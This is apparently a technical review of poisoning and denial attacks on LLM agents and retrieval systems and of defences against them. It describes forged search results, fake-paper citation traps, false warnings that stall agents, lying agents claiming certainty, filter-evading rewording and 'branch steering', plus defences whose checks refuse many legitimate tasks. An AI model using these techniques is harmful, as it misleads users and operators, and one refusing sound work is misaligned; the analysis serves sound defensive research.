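| Model | No attack | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
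| Llama-3-70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| Overall | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

A single false result among ten raised the overall drift rate by 32 percentage points, and four more added only another 18. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control most of what the agent reads. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift rate fell when the share of false results rose from 30% to 50%. The model may have treated the results as suspect and abstained more often, or the drop may have been chance. Zhan and colleagues don't report abstention rates, so readers can't tell from their figures whether a model judges evidence well or often declines to judge it.

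The drift rate also varied with the style of the false text. It was 54.8% for plain news style, 42.4% for a formal style full of citations and 36.9% for informal rumour. A defender who tests only with rumours or formal text may underestimate the risk.

In another experiment, the researchers changed only how confident a claim sounded. Models wrongly rejected true claims 14.5% of the time when the wording was hedged (as in "results suggest") and 6.8% of the time when it was confident. Hedging had little effect on the error rate for false claims, which was 43.1% with hedged wording and 45.7% with confident wording. Zhan and colleagues warn that an attacker could suppress a true claim by restating it cautiously. Models could also wrongly reject an honest security notice that a flaw "may" allow an attack.

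The evidence for this effect is thin. Judging by the percentages, each group had only about 15 claims per model, so the doubling was from roughly five errors to ten. The increase came entirely from Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3. The error counts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not change, and Qwen2.5 made slightly fewer errors with hedged wording.

### Whether a trap of fake papers needs a false belief

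POTEMKIN's other attack is meant to waste the agent's effort. The agent researches the most important papers on a scientific topic by searching, opening papers and following their references. POTEMKIN adds fake papers that cite one another in a circle. Trap entry is the share of runs in which the agent visits at least one fake paper. The wasted share is the share of paper visits that go to fake papers, so an agent that makes three visits to fake papers and one to a real paper has a wasted share of 75%.

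GPT-4o entered the trap in 94.6% of runs and Qwen2.5 in 96.1%. Once inside, the five models wasted about 55% of their steps on average. The length of the circle made almost no difference.

Such traps depend partly on what the agent believes, though Zhan and colleagues argue that they work regardless. The agent usually has to accept that a fake paper is worth reading, and more convincing fakes caught more agents. Papers supposedly from leading venues caught agents in 55.4% of runs, compared with 26.4% for papers with invented venues and obvious oddities. However, DeepSeek-V3 kept following references even after noting that it couldn't find the original papers, which partly supports Zhan and colleagues' argument.

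The detailed results also look less like endless loops than the name "trap" suggests. Zhan and colleagues sorted 2,308 runs by how they ended:

| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never entered the trap | 41.5% |
| It went round once and then used up its budget | 30.6% |
| It entered and relied on a fake paper without going round | 27.0% |
| It returned to fake papers repeatedly | 0.9% |

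In more than a quarter of runs, the agent accepted a fake source and moved on, which is belief manipulation. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 both recommended an invented survey as a key paper. Such an agent may finish on time with a reading list that includes fake papers, so a tester should check the final answer as well as the wasted steps. A purer test of denial would be to delay or block genuine replies, which doesn't require the agent to accept anything false.

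### Agents that look safe because they do little

Llama-3 entered the trap in only 5.6% of runs, far less than any other model. However, it both opened a paper and followed references in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those. Zhan and colleagues call runs that meet this condition "engaged" and recommend treating a model with few of them as untested:

| Model | Trap entry, all runs | Engaged runs | Trap entry, engaged runs |
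|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 201 of 448 | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 110 of 447 | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 245 of 441 | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 297 of 443 | 95.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.6% | 8 of 450 | 87.5% |

Results among engaged runs are fairer to compare than the raw rates, but whether a run counts as engaged depends on what the agent does after the attack has begun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often noticed that an expected paper was missing and fell back on its own knowledge. If it did so before following any references, the run would not count as engaged, even though the model had resisted the trap. Its 50.9% may therefore make it look more vulnerable than it is. A separate problem is that more than half of the runs in which GPT-4o entered the trap don't count as engaged.

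A tester can avoid this by using the clean baseline. If the agent used its scanner on an update when there was no attack, that update belongs in the scanner test whatever the agent does later. The results should still include both rates and the number of runs behind each.

### Whether resisting one attack helps against the other

The abstract of the POTEMKIN paper claims that "resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other", but the paper elsewhere calls the two kinds of robustness independent. If the two kinds were opposed, a company that chose the model least prone to false beliefs would tend to get one that is easy to trap. If they were independent, that choice would not affect the risk of traps.

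The researchers tested whether success in the two attacks is independent by training a simple statistical model to predict when one attack succeeds, then using it to predict success in the other. The AUC was 0.55 when the model was trained on poisoning and tested on traps (95% interval 0.47 to 0.67), and 0.58 in the other direction (0.53 to 0.62). Both are close to 0.5, the score for guessing, although the second interval excludes it. These scores suggest that success in each attack is associated with different features of a run, such as its wording or number of tool calls. They don't show whether the models that resist one attack also tend to resist the other.

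A rank correlation addresses that more directly. Zhan and colleagues repeated the tests on five newer models, with half of the search results poisoned and with fake papers in a circle of three:

| Model | Drift rate | Rank | Trap entry | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 1 | 58.0% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 2 | 51.1% | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 3 | 99.0% | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 4 | 83.9% | 4 |
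| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 5 | 71.4% | 3 |
| Mean | 42.5% | | 72.7% | |

With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 10) / (5 × 24) = 0.5

A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite rankings. The models that resisted poisoning better therefore tended to avoid traps too, which is the reverse of the claim in the abstract. But five models are far too few to settle the matter. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.5 or more would still occur by chance in 27 of the 120 possible orders, or 22.5% of the time. The correlation for the five older models is 0.8, or 0.7 when trap entry is measured only among engaged runs. This sample is just as small, but neither result supports the idea that the two kinds of robustness are opposed.

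Zhan and colleagues also conclude that newer models resist poisoning better but enter traps about as often as before. The average drift rate fell from 58.4% to 42.5%. The newer models' average trap entry rate of 72.7% matches the older models' average only if Llama-3 is left out, which is reasonable given how rarely it followed references.

The newer results also leave out runs in which the model provider's service repeatedly timed out. This removed 19 of Kimi K2.5's 100 poisoning runs and 16 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 100 runs in each test. The timeouts were probably ordinary faults, but a company testing for denial should record them as "no response" and compare their number with the number in the clean baseline.

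A bigger obstacle is that the models checked claims in one attack and surveyed scientific papers in the other, so a model could do well in one simply because that task suited it. Running both attacks on the same updates would remove this problem and allow a comparison within a single agent.

Suppose the update agent gets 100 updates right with no attack. It stays correct on 60 of them when testers plant a false notice and on 50 when they try to stall it. If the two results were unrelated, it would withstand both attacks on about 30 updates. Suppose it withstands both on 40, only the false notice on 20, only the stalling on 10 and neither on 30. The phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no results, is then:

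φ = (40 × 30 − 20 × 10) / √(60 × 40 × 50 × 50) ≈ 0.41

Liu and colleagues compared the two halves of each AgentAbstain pair using phi, a measure of correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. Phi averaged −0.10 over the 17 models and was negative for 15 of them. When a model completed a task correctly, it was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop when the altered version required it. Nobody appears to have published the same calculation for poisoning and denial.

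A company can already test an agent against both goals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest drift rate of the newer models under poisoning but still entered the trap in 58% of runs, so a good result against poisoning would not have justified skipping the trap test.

### Defences that fail the clean test

Testers should repeat the whole procedure, including the clean runs, whenever the company adds a defence. Xiao's false warnings show how a sensible-looking change can backfire. The warnings had no effect on the real status of a task, so the agent should have gone ahead after checking. Xiao measured how often a model completed the original task but failed the version with the warning, first with the normal instructions and then with an added instruction to put caution first:

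| Model | Normal instructions | Caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Under the cautious instruction, Gemini 3 Flash went from resisting the false warnings best to being the easiest model to stop. It still completed 96% of the original tasks, so testing it only on clean runs would not have revealed the problem. The attack stops the agent by giving it a false belief, so a test suite that treats belief manipulation and capability denial separately could miss it.

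For GPT-5.4, the cautious instruction also reduced success on the original tasks from 88% to 71%. Xiao's percentages are out of all 51 tasks, including those the model failed without a warning. Among the tasks it could complete, false warnings stopped it about 31% of the time with normal instructions and 58% with the cautious one. Some failures may not have been abstentions, and each figure comes from one run per task.

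POTEMKIN's tests of two simple defences show the opposite pattern, in which the attacks fail but so does much of the ordinary work. One defence was a perplexity filter, and the other, called spotlighting, told agents to scrutinise what their tools returned:

| Defence | Poisoning succeeded | Trap succeeded | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 48.5% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | 22% | 0% | 48% |
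| Spotlighting | 14% | 0% | 54% |
| Both | 16% | 0% | 58% |

The filter stopped every trap, but it also made the agent lose 35 of every 100 clean tasks. If a successful trap does as much harm as one lost task, and the filter does no other harm, the filter is worthwhile only when attackers reach more than about 42% of tasks. If the attacker instead wants to plant false beliefs, and a wrong answer does as much harm as 20 lost tasks, that threshold falls to about 8%, because the filter prevents 19 wrong answers per 100 poisoned tasks.

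## Combining sources so that a poisoned minority cannot decide

A defender can combine the evidence so that a few false passages can't change the verdict, instead of trying to catch every one.

### Reading each passage separately

An ordinary retrieval system puts all the passages it retrieves into one input, so one passage can change how the model reads the others. CorruptRAG exploits this by describing the correct answer as outdated. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence based on isolate-then-aggregate. It divides the passages into separate groups of one or more, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. A passage that calls the others outdated can then affect only its own group's answer.

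A false answer could still disrupt the combining step, so RobustRAG limits its influence. In one version, software extracts keywords from every answer and gives the model only the frequent ones for its final reply. In the other, software combines all the groups' predictions each time the model picks the next token.

A simple vote shows how much protection this can give. Suppose the update agent reads ten passages about a new driver separately. Seven say "safe", two say "unsafe" and one says nothing useful. If an attacker replaces m of the "safe" passages with "unsafe" ones, the verdict holds as long as:

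7 − m > 2 + m

The vote therefore survives two replacements. A third, which brings the forged share to 30%, reverses the verdict by five votes to four. If the attacker only removes "safe" passages, the condition is 7 − m > 2, so the vote survives four removals.

An attacker who adds forged passages may not control which genuine passages drop out of the top ten. If the useless passage and the two "unsafe" ones drop out first, the vote is 7 to 3 after three forgeries and 6 to 4 after four. This vote can withstand between two and four forged passages, depending on which genuine ones drop out.

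The agent can sometimes use the same arithmetic to infer the honest result from the vote it sees. If the vote is 7 to 2 for "safe" and no more than two passages are forged, the honest vote must also have favoured "safe". If the vote is 5 to 4, two forged passages could have changed the result. The abstract of *Certifiably Robust RAG Against Retrieval Corruption* similarly limits its formal guarantee to "certain queries".

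The margin between the answers matters more than the number of passages, because many passages don't answer the question. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that was asked how many seasons the TV series The O.C. had. Two of the five passages were forged and gave the wrong number. The other three gave no number (some were about pepper spray, which is also abbreviated OC), so the false answer would have won a vote by two to zero.

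*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested this kind of vote against its own poisoning attack. Voting over five passages cut the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2%, and voting over ten cut it to 31.4%. Adding two defences at the retrieval stage lowered it to 21.3%, but answers then took 11 times as long.

### What a certified method guarantees

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines passages before the model writes anything, which avoids generating a separate answer for each passage. By default, it fetches eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group by joining its three embeddings, and measures the distance between two groups as an angle.

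For each group, the software finds the shortest distance within which more than half of all the groups lie. It selects the group with the smallest such distance, on the assumption that groups containing a forged passage will lie further from the rest. The model then answers from a weighted average of the selected group's three embeddings.

The guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of forged passages. With K passages, groups of n and ε forged passages, the condition is:

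C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

Here C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. One forged passage among eight leaves C(7, 3) = 35 clean groups out of 56, which is enough. Two forged passages leave 20, which is too few, so the default guarantee covers only one. If all eight passages originally agreed, a simple vote among them would withstand three forgeries.

When the condition holds, the method limits how far an attacker can move the combined evidence. Suppose a circle of radius R around the original output still contains more than half of the groups, whatever the attacker does with the permitted number of passages. After the attack, a circle around the new output, with a radius of at most R, also contains more than half. The two circles must share at least one group, so the two outputs are at most 2R apart. The software uses a faster approximation, which raises the limit to three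 times an estimated radius.

This limit applies to the embeddings and doesn't guarantee a correct answer. It is also loose, averaging 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) for Mistral-7B under the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions. Embeddings 90 degrees apart have a similarity of zero, so the guarantee permits a very large change in the evidence.

The paper's main text says the method doesn't need forged and clean passages to be clearly separated, but an appendix says the method needs this separation to guarantee that it selects a clean group. A forged vendor notice that closely resembles genuine ones could violate that requirement.

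The measured results are better than the guarantee. In the main comparison, Tan and colleagues describe the poisoning rate as 20%, rounded down, which means one forged passage among eight. The results for Mistral-7B were:

| System | Natural Questions: correct with no attack | Correct under attack | Attack success | HotpotQA: correct with no attack | Correct under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
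| Undefended | 61% | 26% | 46% | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| TrustRAG | 65% | 62% | 3% | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% | 49% | 37% | 3% |

PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success rates, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack. On HotpotQA, about 60% of PRA-RAG's answers under attack were neither correct nor the attacker's choice, compared with 20% for RobustRAG. Some of these may have been "I don't know", which the instructions allowed. Another table in the paper lists PRA-RAG's HotpotQA accuracy without an attack as 38%, so the apparent drop under attack from 49% to 37% may not be real.

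PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. Fetching 16 passages instead of eight raised PRA-RAG's time to 68 seconds. Sampling 200 groups instead of checking all of them reduced that to 11 seconds. Tan and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence.

### Filters that look for suspicious groups

Filtering defences try to remove forged passages before the model answers. They differ in how they identify groups of forged passages. TrustRAG clusters the passages by embedding to find suspiciously similar ones, then compares the rest with the model's internal knowledge.

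*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) clusters the retrieved passages using a different embedding model from the one used for retrieval, and keeps the largest cluster. It also removes any passage that opens by repeating the question, as PoisonedRAG's passages do. An optional third check uses a language model to judge whether each passage contradicts the model's own knowledge.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does almost the opposite. It removes the cluster of passages that scores highest on a combination of size, relevance and similarity between its members, because forged passages written to support one answer tend to resemble one another. In 862 of 900 test cases, all the forged passages fell into a single cluster. GuardRAG never removes a cluster of fewer than three passages, so a lone CorruptRAG document could escape removal.

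ShieldRAG drops passages that share too few or too many words with the question, then has the model answer the question from each remaining passage. It then searches again for evidence on each answer, excluding the passages it has already used. The final answer also draws on the model's own knowledge.

Wei and colleagues compared three of these defences on Natural Questions, using Llama-3.1-8B and five passages per question. They mixed three kinds of attack and added up to five forged documents per question, enough to fill the model's entire input:

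| System | Correct with no attack | Attack success, one forged document | Three forged documents | Five forged documents | Time compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 79% | 22% | 41% | 64% | 1.0× |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 15% | 40% | 58% | 3.4× |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 3% | 7% | 13% | 2.0× |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 3% | 5% | 5% | 4.9× |

RobustRAG gave little protection once forged documents could outnumber genuine ones, as expected of any method that relies on a majority. TrustRAG and ShieldRAG protected much better, but both can use the model's own knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B answered 81% of these questions correctly with no documents. ShieldRAG answered 77% correctly with five forged documents per question, so ignoring the documents would have worked slightly better. The update agent's model can't rely on its own knowledge in this way for a driver released that morning.

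Jiao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with ten passages per question. With three forged passages, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 22% to 32% of the time with no defence, 24% to 30% with RobustRAG and 0% to 12% with GuardRAG, depending on the dataset. RobustRAG helped the weaker Llama-2-13B much more, cutting attack success on HotpotQA from 74% to 33%. GuardRAG needs no extra calls to a language model, so it takes less computation than many other defences.

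TRIS fetched 50 passages per question, five of them forged. Its default filters reduced attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. With TrustRAG, with its optional model check turned off, the attack success rates were 2%, 11% and 20%. Most of TRIS's improvement came from the check for repeated questions, which alone reduced the Natural Questions rate to 4%.

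### Attackers who know the defence

A filter that looks for a particular habit is vulnerable to an attacker who changes it. Three of the papers tested this. The TRIS figures below are for Natural Questions and the others for HotpotQA, so the rows aren't directly comparable:

| Defence | What the informed attacker did | Success of the ordinary attack | Success of the informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
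| TRIS, default filters | Reworded the copied question | 3% | 32% |
| TRIS, with the model check | Reworded the copied question | 9% | 15% |
| GuardRAG | Used feedback from the defence to choose five of 15 forged passages | 8% | 23% |
| ShieldRAG | Rewrote passages up to ten times to pass the word filter | 20% | 27% |

When the attacker of TRIS reworded the five forged passages, an average of 4.97 still reached the top 50. The model check restored much of the protection but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The check also depends on what the model learned in training. On ten questions about later events, it returned no judgment on any passage. The other filters removed all the forged passages in that test, but those passages hadn't been reworded. An attacker who rewords a forged notice about a new driver would therefore face only the default filters.

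These attackers still had limits. Bin Munir and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew their second embedding model or exact thresholds, and Wei and colleagues didn't let the attacker learn from ShieldRAG's final answers. In a 30-question test, passages written to evade TRIS succeeded 20% to 30% of the time against TrustRAG with its model check on. An attack designed for TrustRAG might succeed more often.

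Where RobustRAG's guarantee applies, it holds no matter what the attacker knows, as long as the number of forged passages stays within the limit.

### Questions that a majority gets wrong

Some answers depend on combining several passages. Suppose a code library has a flaw in versions before 4.2, and a new driver uses version 4.1 of that library. If these facts appear in separate notices, an agent that reads each notice on its own can't work out that the driver is unsafe.

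Reading passages in pairs only partly helps. If the agent randomly divides ten passages into five pairs, the two notices have a one-in-nine chance of being together. Pairing also makes forgery easier, because three forged passages in different pairs can control three of the five votes. If each passage had its own vote and all the genuine passages agreed, they would outvote four forgeries.

Wei and colleagues found that, with no attack, RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 81% to 43% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 82% to 71%. Tan and colleagues found no loss on HotpotQA with Mistral-7B. Bin Munir and colleagues, who used a simplified version of RobustRAG, measured 5% accuracy under attack in one test and 53% in a smaller one with the same voting rule, and couldn't explain the difference. The size of the loss evidently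 depends a lot on the implementation.

Copied sources, which should count as one, can also swing a vote. GuardRAG removes near-identical copies, but an attacker can easily have a language model reword them.

A filter that treats similar passages as suspicious can also remove honest evidence. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages, with no attack, GuardRAG's accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. An attacker might exploit this by publishing paraphrases of a genuine security notice so that the filter deletes it, though nobody appears to have tested this.

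The majority of sources can also be wrong when none of them are poisoned. If researchers find a flaw in the driver this morning, there may be one accurate warning and seven older pages that describe the driver as safe. A majority vote would discard the warning. Giving priority to newer pages would fix this case, but it would also help the CorruptRAG attack.

*ReliabilityRAG* instead favours documents from more reliable sources and offers guarantees against limited poisoning. If the update agent gave the vendor's security page eight votes, this morning's warning would outweigh the seven older pages. Anyone who took over that page would also get eight votes. In Jiao and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, attacks on ReliabilityRAG succeeded 14% to 20% of the time when three of the ten passages were forged, and 37% to 46% when five were.

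### Lying agents in groups

A company can also have several agents answer a question and compare their answers. The result depends on which agents communicate with each other and how each agent decides which others to believe.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, connected seven agents in six layouts and made six of them faulty. In a complete network, every agent communicates with every other. In a star, all messages go through a central agent, and in a chain, each agent communicates only with its neighbours. The table shows the average accuracy of the agents before and after they exchanged answers:

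| Layout | Maths problems | Judging safe and unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 63% → 81% | 27% → 74% |
| Star with the sound agent at the centre | 64% → 87% | 34% → 94% |
| Star with a faulty agent at the centre | 71% → 74% | 23% → 34% |
| Chain | 63% → 69% | 23% → 46% |

These results are better evidence that weak agents can learn from a strong one than that a group can resist attack. Six of the seven agents were faulty, but most of those six were simply a weaker model. The groups averaged 63% to 71% on the maths problems before any discussion, which would be impossible if six agents always lied. Each task had only ten questions, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly.

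Zheng and colleagues then had agents adopt answers from more confident neighbours. In one version, a small classifier estimated confidence from each model's internal activity. In a complete network, all seven agents ended with the correct answer even though six had started with a wrong one. In a star network with a faulty centre, an average of only two of the seven ended with the correct answer. The classifier would need access to a lying agent's internal activity, which an outside attacker would be unlikely to give a company.

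The other version asked each agent to state its confidence, and a lying agent can claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* ("Byzantine" refers to parts of a system that may behave arbitrarily or maliciously), using lying agents that gave a weaker model's answers and always reported complete confidence. The paper compared Zheng and colleagues' method with one in which each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores the sender's stated confidence.

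The table shows the accuracy of the four strongest honest agents in complete networks of seven. In the first three tests, the other three agents were one liar and two honest agents running a weaker model:

| Test and strong model | Liars | Trusting stated confidence | Scoring answers on receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common-sense questions, GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
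| AIME 2025 maths, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 maths, GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Even a model as strong as GPT-5.6-sol, which answered every HMMT question correctly on its own, can abandon correct answers when instructed to trust confident neighbours.

In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent compares its neighbours' scores with the score it gives its own answer. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and then revises its answer using the rest. Here F was three, and the agents repeated this for six rounds. Each agent makes one call for its first answer and two in each round, so seven agents need 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 model calls per question.

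The network must also have enough links that, for any two separate sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own set. Discarding F answers then never leaves an agent with none, and good answers can still spread through the network, although agents may not recognise them as good.

More links than this can help a liar when agents trust stated confidence. On the common-sense questions, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell to 17% in the complete network but to 39% in one with fewer links. The complete network was among Zheng and colleagues' best layouts because answers spread easily through it, but false ones do too.

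Lee and colleagues tested only networks of seven or nine agents and one kind of liar, which repeated weak answers. A liar that wrote persuasive arguments might get high scores from the agents receiving them. An overconfident agent can also reject correct answers from its neighbours.

The receivers' scores are also less independent than they look if all the agents run the same model. Suppose seven agents are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. If half of each agent's errors come from a weakness they all share, the majority is wrong at least 5% of the time. An attacker who finds that weakness can exploit it on every question.

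Using models from different companies may not fully solve this, because some jamming documents work on several models. In the one-relation experiments, errors also became more common when three different models discussed the same evidence.

### How strict agreement helps a denial attack

A company can make false approvals rarer by requiring more passages to agree. As with multiple scanners, this makes the agent easier to block.

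Suppose the update agent approves a driver only if at least t of ten passages say "safe". For a good driver, seven passages say "safe", two say "unsafe" and one says nothing useful. An attacker can block approval by removing or replacing 8 − t of the "safe" passages. For an infected driver, suppose seven passages say "unsafe" and two say "safe". The attacker then needs t − 2 forged "safe" passages to get it approved.

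| "Safe" passages required | Passages an attacker must change to block a good driver | Passages an attacker must forge to get an infected driver approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 |

Each extra passage the agent requires makes it one step harder for an attacker to get a false approval and one step easier to block approval. If the agent required eight passages, it would hold this good driver even without an attack.

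Experiments show a similar drawback. When Bin Munir and colleagues raised RobustRAG's keyword threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, the number of correct answers under attack on Natural Questions fell from 11 to 7 out of 30. The attack succeeded twice at each setting, so the stricter threshold reduced correct answers without reducing successful attacks, although the sample is very small.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a much larger downside in a system that answers questions about UK building rules. One defence checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer and withheld the answer if it couldn't confirm this. Every configuration with this check had a low attack success rate, but refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. The check also lowered accuracy by up to 74 percentage points when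 there was no poisoning.

In the main experiment, the check refused answers only because it couldn't confirm them, never because it found that the evidence contradicted them. He therefore argues that an attack success rate of zero isn't evidence of detection unless the refusal rate is reported with it. An attacker who only wants the system to stop answering would count those refusals as successes.

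The update agent could refer close votes to a person instead of automatically holding the update. But with a threshold of seven, an attacker who replaced one "safe" passage for each driver could make the agent refer all ten of the day's updates to that person.

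## Tracing, limiting and repairing an agent's beliefs

Voting helps only an agent with several independent sources, and the update agent has one scanner. If that scanner wrongly reports that a file is clean, the company can still limit the damage after the agent receives the report. The belief "this update is clean" passes through several pieces of software before it leads to an approval or enters the agent's notes, and the company can add a check at each one.

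### What a signature on a scan result proves

The scanner's software signs a reply by combining it with a secret key and attaching the resulting code, which the agent's software checks with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the reply came from someone with the scanner's key and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show that the file is clean, so a false "clean" from a scanner with a corrupted malware list will still carry a valid signature.

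The signature must also cover the time of the scan and the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. Otherwise, an attacker could save a genuine "clean" result and reuse it for a different file. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes similar protection for the Model Context Protocol. Each message carries the server's name, a timestamp, a random number and an authentication code, and the receiver rejects messages that are more than 30 seconds old or repeat a recent number. In strict mode, the receiver also rejects all servers that don't sign their messages. During migration, the default is to accept unsigned servers and warn the user, who may not be watching if the agent works alone.

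Existing standards mostly sign things other than the information an agent receives. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, lets developers sign the card that describes an agent but defines no integrity fields for the messages themselves. The payment protocol AP2 signs mandates that authorise purchases, but text in a product description can still steer a shopping agent into buying something its user didn't want, and the signature on that purchase will be valid.

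Signatures are most useful when a reply passes through a third party. Some agents reach their model through a relay service, which could rewrite the model's output before the agent acts on it. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) places a gateway next to the model and a small program next to the agent. The gateway signs the parts of the output that lead to actions, much as mail servers sign email, and the program checks the signatures.

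Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured what signing can and can't do in a system where one agent reads a request, lists its requirements and passes the list to other agents. When an attacker altered the list in transit, the final decision never broke a requirement if software had signed the list. With unsigned lists, violations were 79.2 percentage points more common. The attacker then inserted a single line before the signing step:

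| Model | Decisions that broke a requirement, no attack | With one line inserted before signing | Legitimate requests an added check refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

Every violation under this attack came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. The added check inspects the list before signing and stopped all of these violations. However, Chen, Zhu and colleagues derived the check's word lists from the attack templates, so a new attack would probably succeed more often. The check's refusals did less harm than they appear to. On Qwen3-8B, the check reduced correctly completed requests by only 8.3 percentage points, so the system would have failed on most of the refused requests anyway.

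### Labels that stay with a belief

When the scanner's reply arrives, the agent's software can attach a provenance label to it. *SoK*, the review of agents' weak points, describes a label that covers a statement's source, integrity, age and path through the system. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should store and copy these labels, because a model might leave them out when it summarises its notes.

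A note's age matters even when its source is honest. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a supplier's document on 30 May containing a payment instruction, planted by an attacker, that is valid only until 30 June. If the agent saves the instruction without that date, it may follow it on 13 July and pay an obsolete account. An expiry date in the label would let software remove the note without judging whether it is true.

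Few researchers work on this step. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 start by poisoning stored content, but only four of the 56 defence papers deal mainly with the integrity, provenance or repair of that content.

### Permissions that depend on the evidence

Most agents have fixed permissions. The update agent, for example, is allowed to approve updates whether it has read a signed scan result or an anonymous forum post. *SoK* calls current authorisation "largely belief-blind" and proposes connecting what the agent believes, what it intends to do, and what the software permits.

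Under this model, every plan must list the beliefs that justify it, with their labels. A belief counts as high-trust only if its evidence score reaches a threshold and its source is verified or attested. The software refuses any high-risk action if the latest plan cites a low-trust belief. Missing or unverifiable justifications count as low-trust. High-risk actions that pass may still go to human review.

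With a threshold of 0.95, the update agent could approve a file based on a signed scan result that scores 0.97, but not based on a forum post with the same score, because the post's source is unverified. The company could choose the threshold from its payoffs, which make approval worthwhile only if the chance of infection is below about 4.8%.

A false "clean" result from a compromised scanner would pass this test, because the scanner is a verified source. The rule could also block good updates. If a plan cites both a signed scan and a forum post that agrees with it, the belief based on the post is low-trust, so the software refuses the approval. An attacker could delay a genuine security fix by praising it in the forum. Ignoring low-trust beliefs when a high-trust one is sufficient would prevent this, but someone would have to define "sufficient" for each action.

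The list of reasons is also a weak point because the model writes it. A forum post might influence the agent's decision without appearing in the list. *SoK* proves that its rule keeps low-trust beliefs from driving high-risk actions, but the proof assumes that the labels and justifications are accurate. The review offers its framework mainly as a way to organise existing research.

### What information-flow tracking stops

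Information-flow tracking labels data, follows it through a program, and blocks it from reaching sensitive places if its label breaks a rule. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this to agents. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL uses two models. A planning model reads only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A reading model extracts information from untrusted content but can't call tools. As the plan runs, software labels each extracted value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a policy before every tool call.

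A command hidden in a vendor notice therefore can't add a step to the update agent's plan, because the planning model never sees the notice. But the plan still depends on outside facts. Suppose the plan is to scan the file, install it if the result is "clean" and hold it otherwise. A forged "clean" result triggers the installation, and the field, value and action are all approved. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering", because the attacker makes the agent take a valid but harmful branch of its own plan.

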